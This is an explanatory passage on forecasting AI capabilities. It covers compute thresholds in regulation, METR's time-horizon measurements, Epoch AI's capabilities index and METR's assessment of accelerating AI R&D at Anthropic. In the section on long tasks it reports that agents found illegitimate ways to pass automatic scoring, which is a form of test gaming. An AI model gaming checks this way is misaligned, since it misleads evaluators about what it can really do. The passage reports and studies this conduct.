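If nobody can list a model's abilities in advance, regulators can instead use training compute, which a developer has to plan before the run and can count afterwards. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for its reporting rules at 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number.

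PaLM was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to leaked figures, PaLM 2 used about three-quarters of the threshold amount. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the threshold.

Developers also used compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra compute. OpenAI's policy of that December called for tests at every doubling. Between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, a fourfold rule would have required one round of tests and a twofold rule three. Frequent tests would detect a jump in ability soon after it happened, but they don't make the jump predictable.

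Raw compute has become a poor legal threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a sixth each year, as the estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues suggests, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take 10²⁵ / 36, or 2.8 × 10²³, two years later. That is slightly less than GPT-3 used in 2020. Minerva is an earlier example of the problem, because its extra training would add very little to any compute total. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, some of which advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the American threshold would probably miss them. Thresholds still work reasonably well for exempting the great majority of developers, who never come near them.

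### Time horizons

By 2026 the best-known capability forecasts no longer have parameters or training compute on the horizontal axis. They have the release date.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, plots a model's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. The measurement works like this:

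1. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where that curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is based on how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. GPT-5's success rate also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

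The horizons have grown roughly exponentially with model release date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, or about 3.6-fold growth a year, and 131 days for models since 2023, or about 7-fold growth a year. After METR corrected a mistake in March, the estimate since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, puts current growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small share of compute spending.

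Time horizons avoid some of the problems with benchmarks like MMLU. They aren't capped at 100%, and an hour of expert work means more to an employer than a percentage on an exam. But the tasks have clearer instructions than real work and are scored automatically, and the people METR hired knew as little about the background as a new employee would. METR estimates that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result.

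The method also lacks enough long tasks to test the strongest models. Since May 2026 METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and several of the strongest models have no published horizon. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes, because the agents had found illegitimate ways to pass. Extending the trend to a week or a month of work relies on growth that METR measured mostly on shorter tasks.

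### An index in place of a benchmark

Epoch AI's alternative is to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. New and harder tests can join the index as old ones fill up, so models that took quite different exams end up on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025 fix the scale at 130 and 150 points. Epoch AI publishes the scores, and a few of them show what happened to parameter count as a guide to ability:

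| Model | Released | Parameters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 110 |
| PaLM 2, largest version | May 2023 | 340 billion (leaked) | 115 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 112 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 129 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 142 |

Mistral 7B matched a model from the same month that had 25 times as many parameters. The intervals around the early scores are wide (106 to 127 for PaLM 2), so small differences between them are not meaningful, but Gemma 4's lead of 13 points over a model 13 times its size is well outside them.

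The scores follow a much clearer trend when plotted against release date. Since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that growth nearly doubled then.

The line's forecasts were fairly accurate at first, then too low. Adding 14 points a year to o1-mini's score of 137 in September 2024 gives 149 at GPT-5's release date, one below its actual 150, and about 167 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, which puts it about half a year ahead of the line. They point out that this is a single data point.

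### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Extrapolating a capability trend over calendar time requires assuming that research continues at its usual speed. METR examined that assumption at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, spending eleven weeks interviewing people there and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

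Part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

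METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but called that guess substantially uncertain. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's figures are therefore more useful as evidence that something has changed at Anthropic than as a basis for other people's calculations.

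In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the result should have surprised nobody. He notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for one step up and otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. If so, outside forecasters are fitting their curves to delayed and incomplete data. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the findings as meaning that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

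### Why compute alone now forecasts poorly

Forecasting capabilities from training compute was reasonable in 2022 because little else was changing. GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM were all dense models that developers tested mainly with few-shot prompts, so a forecaster who knew the training compute of a fourth such model had most of the information needed to predict its capabilities.

The gains since 2024 depend on things this number leaves out, above all reinforcement learning. A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers, so its score depends on how long the user lets it work as well as on how it was trained. Hardware supply gives a rough check on how much of the gains compute could explain. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index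 began rising faster. The comparison is loose because new capacity serves users as well as training, but if the acceleration had come mainly from more chips, growth in capacity should have sped up too.

Plotting capabilities against the date avoids these problems by combining compute, algorithms, data, spending and now AI's own contribution to research. But forecasters can't use the resulting curve to predict what eight times the compute would yield, which was the question PaLM's developers faced, or what would happen if spending stalled or a government limited the size of training runs. Those forecasts require separating the inputs again, and the company data that would help most are largely secret.
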